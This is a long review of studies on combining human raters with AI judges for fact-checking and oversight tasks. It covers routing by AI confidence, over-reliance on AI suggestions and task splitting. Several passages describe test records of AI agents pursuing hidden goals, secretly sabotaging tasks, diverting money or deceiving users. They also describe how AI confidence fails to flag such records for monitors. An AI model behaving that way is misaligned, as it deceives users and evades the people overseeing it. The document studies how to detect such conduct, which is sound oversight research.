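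Showing raters the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict together had the largest effects in both directions. When the AI was right, they scored 86%, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. Their overall average was 69.8%, which implies that they scored only about 45% when the AI was wrong, down from 61.5%. People who would have caught the mistake by themselves over-relied on the AI, accepting its well-organized case for the wrong answer. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

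Showing raters the AI's confidence did not solve this problem. The displayed confidence could not exceed 62% on these 280 sentences, and the researchers told raters they could read it as the chance that the AI's information had led it to the right answer. Raters who saw a verdict with such low confidence still did worse on the AI's mistakes than people who saw no AI output.

Quoted evidence, by contrast, helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The checker did the tedious work of finding relevant passages on the web. Raters saw these as a numbered list of short, exact quotes with links, and had to decide for themselves what the quotes implied. Raw search results, which contained the same passages among many others, made no clear difference, so the selection seems to matter. Jain and colleagues point out that their measure of over-reliance depends only on the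 AI's final verdict. When that verdict was wrong, some of the quotes behind it may still have been sound, which could be why the evidence did no harm.

Every form of assistance also increased the time raters spent per sentence. Raw search results added the most time, and evidence added considerably more than most other forms. The researchers suggest that raters may have been following the links and reading the pages. If so, part of the benefit came from getting people to do more checking, which would raise costs for a company that paid them by the hour.

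For the debate, raters saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. The researchers could take both from the checker's 50 runs, since on doubtful sentences a good share of the runs reached the opposite verdict. Debate removed both the over-reliance and the benefit that came with a single full output. Raters did about as well as people working alone, whether the AI's majority verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored the outputs. The experiment was a weak test of debate as a method, because raters were given twice as much text as in the next longest kind of assistance and nobody had trained the model to argue a side.

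Other fact-checking experiments have also found that a good AI verdict doesn't automatically make a person more accurate. In a randomized trial described in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but showing people its fact-checks did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own information, and put in less effort when the AI was confident. Both habits are visible in the DeepMind results. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still rejected its correct answer about one time in seven.

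The finding about evidence is less secure than it appears in the table. Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of assistance that beat working alone, with a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any real effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant by chance about 37% of the time. Evidence also did significantly better than only two of the other kinds of assistance, debate and the verdict with confidence. Over-reliance is much better supported where the AI's reasoning accompanied its verdict, with p-values below 0.001. Support is weak where only a confidence figure accompanied the verdict (0.042), and one of the conditions listed in the table as unchanged had an estimated effect nearly as large as that one. So the data don't support a firm rule that a verdict is safe unless it comes with a confidence figure.

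### The 91.3% result

The ten versions had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote. To test how evidence would affect the routed judge, the researchers ran the evidence version again for 375 hours, opened it to everyone who had taken part before, and collected 6.42 ratings per sentence. Individual raters scored 75.1% on the doubtful sentences, and their majority vote scored 84.5%. Using that majority vote in place of the unassisted one raised the routed judge's score from 89.3% to 91.3%.

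A majority that is right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences gets about 237 of them right, 67 more than the AI, and 67 out of 1,918 is 3.5 percentage points. On balance, the combination corrected more than a quarter of the AI's errors, up from one in eight. This is the study's best result, and the paper presents it as a benefit of adding assistance to routing.

The 89.3% and 91.3% figures came from separate experiments, which differed in more than the evidence. Some of the later raters had done the task before, in some cases more than once. The later raters also cast about one more vote per sentence, which by itself tends to make a majority vote more accurate. A fair test would have compared assisted and unassisted raters with the same experience, working at the same time in panels of the same size.

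### What happened when raters improved

Jain and colleagues ran that test themselves and reported it in an appendix. In a later wave, groups of raters checked all 1,918 sentences under one of four conditions: alone; with quoted evidence; with evidence, reasoning and verdict; or with all of that plus the confidence figure. Anyone in the pool could take part, including people with practice from earlier waves or from other teams' fact-checking projects. The researchers used the same number of ratings per sentence, 3.61 on average, for every condition.

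The unassisted raters had become much better. Individually, they scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the ten-version experiment. That 6.8-point improvement is slightly larger than the 6 points that evidence had added earlier.

With raters this good, evidence added almost nothing:

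| Doubtful sentences go to | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Raters working alone | 90.3% |
| Raters with quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of that and confidence | 88.9% |

The difference between 90.3% and 90.5% is about four sentences. Choosing the best threshold for each condition separately made little difference, giving 90.4% for the raters working alone and 90.7% for those with evidence. Mixing the methods, for example by giving raters evidence on the most doubtful sentences and the full output on the moderately doubtful ones, did not help either.

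Seeing the AI's full output lowered the experienced raters' individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. The earlier raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict had averaged 69.8%, slightly above what they managed alone. Seeing the AI's full written case seems to have brought both groups to about the same accuracy.

The researchers also offered some raters double pay for the hour if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters working without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that people who try harder are more useful where the AI fails. Evidence no longer gave raters a significant advantage when they were offered the bonus (72.4% against 68.9%). The bonus also did not stop over-reliance on the AI. Among raters offered a bonus, those who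 saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on its mistakes than those who worked alone.

Much of the routed judge's rise from 89.3% in the first wave to 91.3% probably came from practice and the larger panel. Experienced raters working alone had already brought it to 90.3%, with fewer votes per sentence, and evidence added 0.2 points in the only comparison where everything else was equal. Evidence may still have helped the less experienced people in the larger panel, as it seems to have done in the ten-version experiment, but the study provides no way to separate that effect from those of practice and panel size.

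Practice also greatly reduced the number of human ratings the judge needed. Sending each doubtful sentence to a single experienced rater, with no vote and no assistance, gave a routed accuracy of 89.7%, compared with 89.3% from a majority of about five first-wave raters. This took 280 ratings to gain about 38 additional right answers, or around seven ratings for each, whereas the first wave had needed about 50 for each.

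This may be the most useful part of the paper for an organization that wants to combine people and AI as judges. It suggests that keeping and training a stable group of raters can help at least as much as a clever interface, and that an assistant tested on newcomers may be useless or harmful to the same people a few months later. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that teach raters instead of supplying answers. The later wave can't show how much of the improvement came from learning, though, because the raters who came back may have been more able or more interested than those who didn't.

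### How far the results can be trusted

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave the best routed accuracy on the same sentences they then used to report that accuracy. This inflates the reported accuracy, and Jain and colleagues name it as a key limitation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gain. A range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and with ratings from a later, partly different group, the best thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72. But both groups rated the same sentences, with the same AI confidence scores, so the later ratings couldn't show whether the threshold would work on new sentences.

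The gain is also small enough for chance to matter. If people and the AI made independent errors on the 280 doubtful sentences, only people would be right on about 79 of them and only the AI on about 49. The net gain of 30 sentences would have a 95% range of roughly 8 to 52, or 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points on the full set. This range does not account for having picked the best threshold. The first-wave result is therefore good evidence that routing helped, but weak evidence of the size of the gain.

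The same threshold is not guaranteed to help on other tasks. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that when two or more judges each give well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into answers will do worse than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless it practically always follows the same judge. The DeepMind rule switches between judges, so its success depended on people doing better than the AI where the AI was unsure. If people had been right on only half of the doubtful sentences, the same threshold would have lost about 1.5 points instead of gaining 1.6. A company can find out whether the threshold would help only by collecting human answers and checking them against an answer key.

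The key is also a weak point. It consists of majority votes by trained fact-checkers. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but fact-checkers presumably make the most mistakes on the doubtful sentences. If trained and untrained people tend to misread the same sentences, the key would count some shared human errors as human successes. The net gain was only 30 sentences, so even a small number of these errors would affect the result.

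The experiment covered only one kind of task, which *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* gives as a reason for testing others. Bridgers gave good reasons for starting with facts. People already find fact-checking hard, and the right answers are less a matter of opinion than in most judging. Those same features make it a poor guide to questions such as whether an agent exceeded its instructions, where there may be no web page to quote. Checking a single sentence also doesn't require following a long chain of actions. And the sentences came from ordinary use of a chatbot that nobody had trained against this judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge can resist reward hacking.

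AI fact-checking has also improved. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes running an AI agent overnight on 82 photos that people had been sharing on X. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, judged the results far beyond what one person in a thousand could do. A stronger checker can reduce what people add by giving low-confidence verdicts on fewer sentences and getting more of those verdicts right. If the low-confidence share fell from 14.6% to 5% and people's lead on it from 10.8 points to 5, routing those sentences to people would add only a quarter of a percentage point to overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target for this reason, but they also argue for keeping people involved because of human values and trust, which accuracy figures don't measure.

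They expect this kind of experiment to become harder to run, because it needs experts who are clearly better than the AI to write the answer key. Fact-checking recent news already presents a similar problem. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) hired seven professional fact-checkers to assess 174 claims less than a day old and compared their verdicts with those of an AI system that searches the web. The evidence on such new claims is thin and still changing, and there may be no settled answer to check the verdicts against. When the professionals and the AI disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

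## The 2026 study across nine sets of questions

The fact-checking gain would matter much more to Sampura if it carried over to other kinds of judging. The volunteers in the fall 2025 project tested whether it did and found almost no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, AI alone answered 68.9% of the 952 questions correctly, and the majority answer from human raters was correct on 49.9%. The best way of routing questions between them reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than AI alone.

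### The questions and the judges

Xu and colleagues took 1,886 items from nine existing question sets that already had answer keys. Six of the sets test knowledge, reasoning or the reading of long texts. The other three concern deception. Each item in those three is a record of a conversation or of an agent's work, and the judge decides whether the AI in it is behaving suspiciously. The AI was pursuing a hidden goal in about two-thirds of these records, and the rest are controls.

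The AI judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers grouped free-text answers that meant the same thing, took the most common answer as the verdict, and averaged the confidence stated with that answer. Unlike the DeepMind researchers, they tuned and tested on separate items, using 40% to rescale these averages and choose the routing thresholds, and the other 60% to measure accuracy.

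The human judges were 420 people from Prolific who had experience of checking AI output but no special knowledge of the subjects. They spent about three minutes on each item, and the majority of three answers counted as the human verdict. They could search the web and use AI tools as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI, so "unassisted" means only that the researchers showed them no AI output. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), automated checks flagged 8% of 50 Prolific respondents for using language models on a five-minute survey, whereas these judges had permission to use AI and faced much harder questions. Judges who asked a chatbot would tend to repeat an AI's mistakes, which would make people look less useful as a second opinion than they are.

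GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on one set of short factual questions, so the researchers left it out of the routing tests. These are the results on the other eight:

| Set | Task | Test items | Human majority | AI | Routed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts found by web search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
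| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | Deception | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Deception | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Deception | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
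| All | | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |

Three of the four extra right answers came from FACTS Search, the set closest to the DeepMind task. The gain there, from 86.7% to 88.3%, is about as large as DeepMind's, but three questions are too few to treat it as a replication.

### Why routing added so little

One cause is that people could correct few of the AI's errors. The 952 items divide as follows:

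| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority right | 390 | 85 | 475 |
| Human majority wrong | 266 | 211 | 477 |
| Total | 656 | 296 | 952 |

The opportunity is the 85 items, or 8.9%, that people got right and the AI got wrong. It would have been about 15.5% if their errors had been independent, but people and the AI mostly found the same questions hard. People got 59% of the items right where the AI was right and only 29% where it was wrong. The choice of questions also reduced the opportunity, because Xu and colleagues looked for sets on which AI clearly outperformed laypeople on many items, and a wide gap in accuracy leaves less for people to add.

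Still, an oracle router would have gained 8.9 points, and the real one gained 0.4. The other cause is that the AI's confidence did not separate the 85 items from the rest. Its average confidence, after rescaling, was:

| Who was right | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 |
| AI only | 0.77 |
| People only | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.52 |

A router that sends people the AI's least confident answers will mostly pick questions that people can't answer either. Raising the threshold far enough to reach the 85 questions that only people get right also brings in many that only the AI gets right, which are three times as common. The router sent people just 9 of the 85. The net gain was four, so it must also have replaced about five of the AI's right answers with wrong human ones. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have gained only six.

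In the fact-checking experiment, people did better than the AI where it was unsure, but in this study they did not. On 122 test items chosen for the AI's low confidence, the human majority scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. Jain and colleagues had warned that routing needs an AI whose accuracy rises with its confidence, and that many AI raters may not meet this condition. These results show that meeting the condition isn't enough if people's accuracy falls as fast as the AI's on items where the AI is less confident.

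A gain of four items is also well within chance. If the router won nine items and lost five, the 95% range for the gain runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Xu and colleagues had aimed for at least 1,500 items, which their simulations suggested would give a 90% chance of detecting a gain as large as DeepMind's. Dropping one set and reserving 40% of the rest left them with 952, and the effect was a quarter of the size they had planned for. They estimated that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. A test at the usual threshold reports an effect 5% of the time even when there is none, so this study could hardly have distinguished a 0.4-point gain from no gain. The result suggests that the gain from routing is smaller on these tasks than it was in fact-checking, but it doesn't prove that routing is useless on them.

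### Confidence on the deception sets

The deception sets matter most for oversight, and the AI's confidence was least useful on them. Xu and colleagues computed confidence in 39 ways, including rescaled versions. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81 on the 191 items where the AI was least confident, which came from all eight sets. On the 306 deception items, no method scored above 0.52, and chance is 0.5.

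Rescaling could not fix this. For one measure, the share of repeated answers that agreed, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 25 points to 5 but left the AUROC at 0.51. This is close to the extreme case that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes, in which a model gives every answer the same confidence.

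The results for the 39 methods call for some caution because only 30 of the deception items had separate repeated answers available for this analysis. Many of the methods were therefore tested on very few items, although the simplest measure covered all 306 and also scored 0.51. The paper also gives two accounts of SHADE-Arena, the set of agent records. An appendix attributes the failure to this set, because the model was wrong on about 40% of the records while remaining highly confident. Elsewhere the paper describes the model as underconfident on this set, with accuracy that rises with confidence. If the second account is right, confidence may carry some information within SHADE-Arena that is lost when the researchers pool it with two easier sets.

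Xu and colleagues nevertheless call deception a particularly promising area for human–AI teams, because the oracle's gain was largest there. It reached 21.9 points on SHADE-Arena, and the three deception sets together supplied 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. But these sets use yes-or-no questions, so coin flips would have corrected 24 or 25 of the AI's 49 errors. On SHADE-Arena alone, replacing the human raters with coin flips would still have given the oracle a gain of about 21 points. Most or all of the apparent gain could therefore be luck, which no router could exploit.

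The human majority was right on about 66% of the deception items. Since about two-thirds of the records are deceptive, a rater who called every record suspicious would have done about as well.

The answer key may be partly to blame. In SHADE-Arena, the researchers counted a record as harmless if the agent completed its official task and failed to complete its hidden one. An agent that attempted sabotage and failed would therefore count as harmless, and a judge who flagged the attempt would lose a point, even though flagging it is the right answer for an overseer.

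The better argument for including people is that their errors seemed to differ in kind from the AI's. The volunteers read the disagreements and found that people detected social manipulation and frauds familiar from daily life, while the AI detected technical threats and small departures from instructions. In Hidden Agenda the separation was almost complete. Such a pattern would be very useful for routing, because a router could sort records by type without using confidence. But that set had only seven test items that people alone got right and six that the AI alone got right, and the volunteers looked for the pattern after seeing the answers. When Shi and colleagues later turned this and similar patterns into routing rules, the rules did not carry over to their tasks.

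### Showing raters the AI's two likeliest answers

The volunteers also tested two kinds of assistance, using only the 191 items on which the AI was least confident. In the simpler kind, GPT-5-mini, which could search the web or run code, gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Raters saw both answers beside the question, then gave their own answer and their confidence in it.

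The table gives accuracy on the 122 of these items in the test portion. AI alone scored 37.7% on them. The last column is for subtask delegation, in which the AI splits a question into parts and asks people about some of them.

| | Unassisted | Two likeliest answers | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single raters, all 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |
| Single raters, 46 items the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
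| Single raters, 76 items the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| Majority vote, all 122 items | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% |

Seeing two answers raised single raters' accuracy by 9.9 points, to just above the AI's own. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. Weighting each by its number of items shows where the improvement came from:

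$$\frac{46 \times 17.4 + 76 \times 5.3}{122} \approx 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9$$

Two-thirds of it came from items the AI had already answered correctly. That adds little to a combined judge, which could have used the AI's answers on those items without asking anyone.

Xu and colleagues describe the pattern as over-reliance, but the average doesn't quite show that, since assisted raters did no worse on the AI's mistakes than people working alone. They also had little room to do worse, because they started from 19%, far below the fact-checking raters. Over-reliance does show up on particular questions. On 15 of the 191 items, the unassisted majority was right, but the assisted majority went wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Some of these questions were tedious, such as those with deeply nested logical expressions, and others depended on a sense of humor. On 24 items, the assisted majority followed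 a correct suggestion and did better than the unassisted majority, often because the suggestion told people what to look for in a long text.

According to the volunteers, a suggestion helps when it is easy to check, but otherwise people tend to accept it or stick with their first impression. Raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

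*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an independent experiment, found much the same. People received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With more detailed advice and explanations, the share of cases in which they followed good advice or rejected bad advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Nearly all of this increase came from people agreeing with the AI more often, whether its advice was good or bad, which raises the share when the AI is usually right. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

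Voting removed most of the benefit. With three raters per item, the two suggestions raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, or four items, presumably because a majority vote already cancels many of the mistakes that suggestions help a single rater avoid. The oracle's score fell slightly on the majority answers, from 53.3% to 51.6%, but rose from 49.7% to 53.0% for single raters. A company that already pays for three raters per item would probably gain little from such suggestions.

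### Splitting a question into parts

Subtask delegation was meant to use people only where the AI needed them. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them all, and gave each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Raters saw the whole list and had to supply their own answer wherever the AI's confidence was below 0.8. They could also correct the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. On average, it split each question into about nine parts, fewer than two of which required a human answer.

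Delegation did best on questions that break into separate lookups. One FACTS Search question required identifying a politician who had joined a certain council in the same year as two other events. A person can look up each fact independently, and the AI can put them together. On this set, delegation scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. The set has only 20 questions, so the lead over people is two right answers.

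Accuracy on the long stories rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people contributed almost nothing to the increase. The AI passed them only 0.5% of the parts, and it also scored 62.5% without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, delegation produced two correct answers to 11 questions, while people and the AI had each got none right on their own.

Delegation got one of 12 graduate-level science questions right, compared with six for unassisted people. On some of them, the AI answered every part with a confidence of at least 0.9, asked people nothing, and reached the wrong answer. Delegation uses the AI's own confidence to determine when to involve people, so it misses confident mistakes, as a router does.

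It got all 17 deception items wrong. In one record, an AI tutor discusses gardening with a user while trying to lead them into something unsafe. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, choose ground cover and keep cats away. None of the ten was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which was the question the judge was supposed to answer. In an agent record where money went to an unauthorized account, the model similarly produced 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all with high confidence and sent none to a person.

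A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is stranger than a low score, because a judge that always answered "not suspicious" would have been right on any controls among the 17. Many of the final answers may not have addressed suspicion at all, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can detect deception in smaller pieces. The volunteers proposed telling the model what kind of task it was splitting, or showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages marked. Shi and colleagues revised both kinds of assistance before using them again.

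When Xu and colleagues analyzed single raters' answers, they also found that routing beat AI alone on the 122 low-confidence items, with p-values below 0.001. This is hard to reconcile with the raw scores, which were at most about two points above the AI's 37.7%. The difference was not significant for majority votes.

### One small model and no experts

All of these results depend on one AI model. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions and leave people less to correct, but it might also be better at recognizing when it was unsure. The study can't show which effect would matter more.

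Most of the questions come from public tests, and GPT-5-mini may have seen some of them during training. That would raise its scores and perhaps its confidence, and make people look less useful than they would on new material. This is less of a concern for the deception records, because the researchers got the transcripts privately from the people who made them. An error in preparing the GPQA Diamond questions favored the human raters. The correct answer was always listed first, and raters chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice sets.

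The lack of experts probably matters more. Three minutes from a layperson is a poor test of what people can contribute to graduate-level chemistry, and no interface can supply the knowledge they lack. Experts may also be harder to mislead. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and Prolific participants made judgments about tutoring with help from an AI. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. When they saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, the tutors were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for the Prolific participants.

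## The October 2026 study of safety tasks

In the fall 2025 project, the AI was 19 points more accurate than people, often on questions no layperson could answer. For the October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to real oversight, on which people and AI were almost equally accurate. Committees of three raters working alone were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. An oracle router, which picks the correct answer whenever either the committee or the model has it, would have scored 78.0%. No real router in the study came close to that score. Both kinds of AI assistance made raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

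### The tasks and the judges

The items come from eight datasets in six domains: facts, reasoning, values, bias, deception and unsafe actions by agents. The volunteers applied the rules on realism, answer keys and AI accuracy. They also required that people and models be able to answer in the same format as the key, because otherwise nobody could compare their answers item by item.

They used 794 items to fit the routers and the other 3,163 to test them. The table shows how unassisted committees and Sonnet did on the test items, in percent:

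| Dataset | What the judge decides | Test items | People right | Sonnet right | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four answers about a culture are true | 1,227 | 71 | 73 | 11 | 13 |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should do a task or refuse | 511 | 85 | 78 | 10 | 4 |
| Attune | Which of two replies suits an emotional conversation | 412 | 46 | 53 | 17 | 24 |
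| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 371 | 47 | 47 | 15 | 15 |
| FACTS | The answer to a question that needs web search | 240 | 80 | 81 | 10 | 11 |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles, sarcasm, cartoon captions | 238 | 40 | 49 | 11 | 21 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent is secretly sabotaging its task | 106 | about 60 | 69 | 16 | about 24 |
| Diff-Aware | When to treat groups of people differently | 58 | 38 | 84 | 7 | 53 |

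CulturalBench makes up almost two-fifths of the test items, so the overall averages depend heavily on a cultural knowledge quiz. The 70% rule applied only to the model used for screening. Sonnet scored above 70% on four of the eight datasets, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the other AI judge, scored 89% on FACTS.

The 416 raters came from a pool that Prolific calls AI taskers. People join it by passing an assessment, according to Prolific's help page for participants, *AI taskers*. Prolific's sales page, *Access the top 1% of AI taskers, on demand*, says the assessment includes ranking AI outputs and spotting factual errors. Although the raters were laypeople in law, medicine and computer security, they had therefore judged AI outputs before.

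Shi and colleagues collected the ratings between 23 July and 22 August 2026. Each item received three ratings from people working alone and three from people using each of two kinds of assistance, for a total of 35,613 judgments. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the committee's verdict. Sonnet and Gemini each answered every item five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its verdict.

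### Which mistakes people could correct

Of the 3,957 items, the people alone were right on 12.7% (about 500) and Sonnet alone was right on 15.5% (about 610). Both were wrong on 22%. That figure would have been only 13% if their errors had been independent, so people and AI still tend to fail on the same items.

Two AI models share even more of their failures. Suppose a company already uses Sonnet and wants a second opinion. On the test items, Gemini and the human committees were almost equally accurate, but they differed in how often they were right where Sonnet was wrong:

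| Second judge | Accuracy | Right where Sonnet is wrong | Wrong where Sonnet is right | Oracle with Sonnet | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 64.9% | 7.9% | 10.0% | 74.9% | 0.60 |
| People | 64.6% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 79.1% | 0.41 |

People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Shi and colleagues did not test why, but the most likely reason is that AI companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so the models learn the same misreadings. Raters have also learned from daily life, which the models have not. The clearest case is SafeAgent. On its tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. The same counts for people and Gemini were 20 and 8.

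The two models also made a similar mistake on Liar's Bench, where some items are reports from an AI trading agent that has received an insider tip. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, while people wrongly called only two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. For Gemini, the counts were 21 and three. But each model caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that the models missed.

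A person is a more promising second opinion than another model, but only if there is a way to tell which judge to believe. Compared with Gemini, people offer more corrections but also more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a system chose at random whenever only one of the two judges was right, it would score about one point below Sonnet alone with either partner.

A low correlation can also come from noise. On Liar's Bench, a yes-or-no test, people scored slightly below 50%, and when they disagreed with Sonnet, they were right about half the time. Random guesses would have been right in 53% of such disagreements, because Sonnet was wrong on 53% of the items. The insider-trading reports suggest that people have some skill on part of the dataset, but across the whole dataset, a router would have gained at least as much from random guesses as from people's answers. But on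 SafeAgent, people were right in nearly three-quarters of their disagreements with Sonnet, compared with 22% for random guessing.

Some of the opportunity on CulturalBench may not need people. Judges could mark any number of the four answers as true, but 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer. People beat Sonnet by 96 items to 23 when it marked several answers as true, but Sonnet beat people by 133 to 20 when it marked exactly one. A developer might recover many of those 96 items by telling the model that usually only one answer is true.

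### The revised assistance

Both kinds of assistance were new versions of methods from the first volunteer project. In the simpler one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with a short argument for each, and the rater chose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* had reported that raters fixated on the AI's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues therefore shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence.

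In the other method, Gemini split the task into subtasks and answered each one several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled in a suggestion that the rater could change, and it left the other subtasks to the rater. It could then split unresolved subtasks further, over several rounds, before combining everything into a final answer for the rater to review. In the first project, splitting had failed on every deception item because the question about deception was lost in the splitting. This time Gemini had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it.

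Average accuracy changed little. Committees went from 62.5% alone to 61.7% with listed answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But where Sonnet was wrong, listed answers cut the committees' accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. Where Gemini was wrong, subtasks cut it from 36.2% to 21.8%. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed answers, compared with Sonnet | +7.3 | −16.1 | −0.8 |
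| Subtasks, compared with Gemini | +11.5 | −14.4 | +2.0 |

Both models were right on nearly two-thirds of the items, so a modest gain there can offset a much larger loss on the remaining third. Weighting each change by its share of the items gives the overall figures:

$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx -0.8$$

$$0.634 \times 11.5 - 0.366 \times 14.4 \approx +2.0$$

Subtasks look like a small improvement for someone who will use only the raters' answers, but a loss for someone building a combined judge. The share of items on which people could correct Gemini fell from 13.2% to about 8%, which lowered the oracle's score from 76.6% to about 71.4%. With listed answers, the oracle's score for Sonnet fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

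This is clearer evidence of over-reliance than the first project produced, because raters' accuracy in that project had little room to fall on the questions the AI got wrong. However, "AI wrong" refers to the model's separate answer to the question, which was not always what the rater saw.

### Where assistance helped and where it hurt

On the Diff-Aware test items, both methods raised the committees' accuracy by more than 30 points, from 38% alone to 69% with listed answers and 72% with subtasks. But Sonnet scored 84% by itself and Gemini 72%, so the committees with help were no more accurate than either model alone.

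The largest loss was on FACTS, where listed answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, probably because Sonnet could search the web when it answered these questions as a judge but not when it suggested answers to raters. People who would otherwise have looked up the answer had to choose among Sonnet's guesses from memory or ignore them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats what the AI adds to a person's existing knowledge as one of two main factors that determine whether its advice helps. Sonnet probably added very little on these questions.

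FACTS also explains the small overall loss with listed answers. Accuracy on its 300 questions fell by 26.3 points, or about 79 correct answers, while the net loss over all 3,957 items was only about 32. Without FACTS, listed answers would have raised average accuracy by a little over one point. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that listed answers make raters less accurate in general.

The losses on safety items are harder to explain by missing search. On Liar's Bench, listed answers lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with listed answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Assisted raters were more willing to let the robot go ahead. A company that cares more about preventing harm than avoiding needless refusals would consider this a bad tradeoff even if average accuracy had improved.

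When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another one on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. Either Sonnet's argument for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people chose that answer for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first.

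In one Liar's Bench conversation, for example, a user asks which statement about eating disorders fits their demographic, and the assistant picks "statistically less likely", which presumes the user is male. The user then asks directly about their gender, and the assistant replies that it has no information about it. All three unassisted raters recognized the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's list included both that reading and an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters judged it truthful.

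With subtasks, people often had little left to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. In one Attune item, a user worries that streaming has changed the art of writing. Gemini split the comparison of two replies into questions such as which reply validated the user's concern better, then answered them in favor of the second reply. All three raters who had this help chose the second reply, while the three working alone chose the first, as did the person whose preference counted as correct. The assisted raters took between one and six minutes, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the others, so they seemed to be deliberating carefully even though Gemini had supplied each step.

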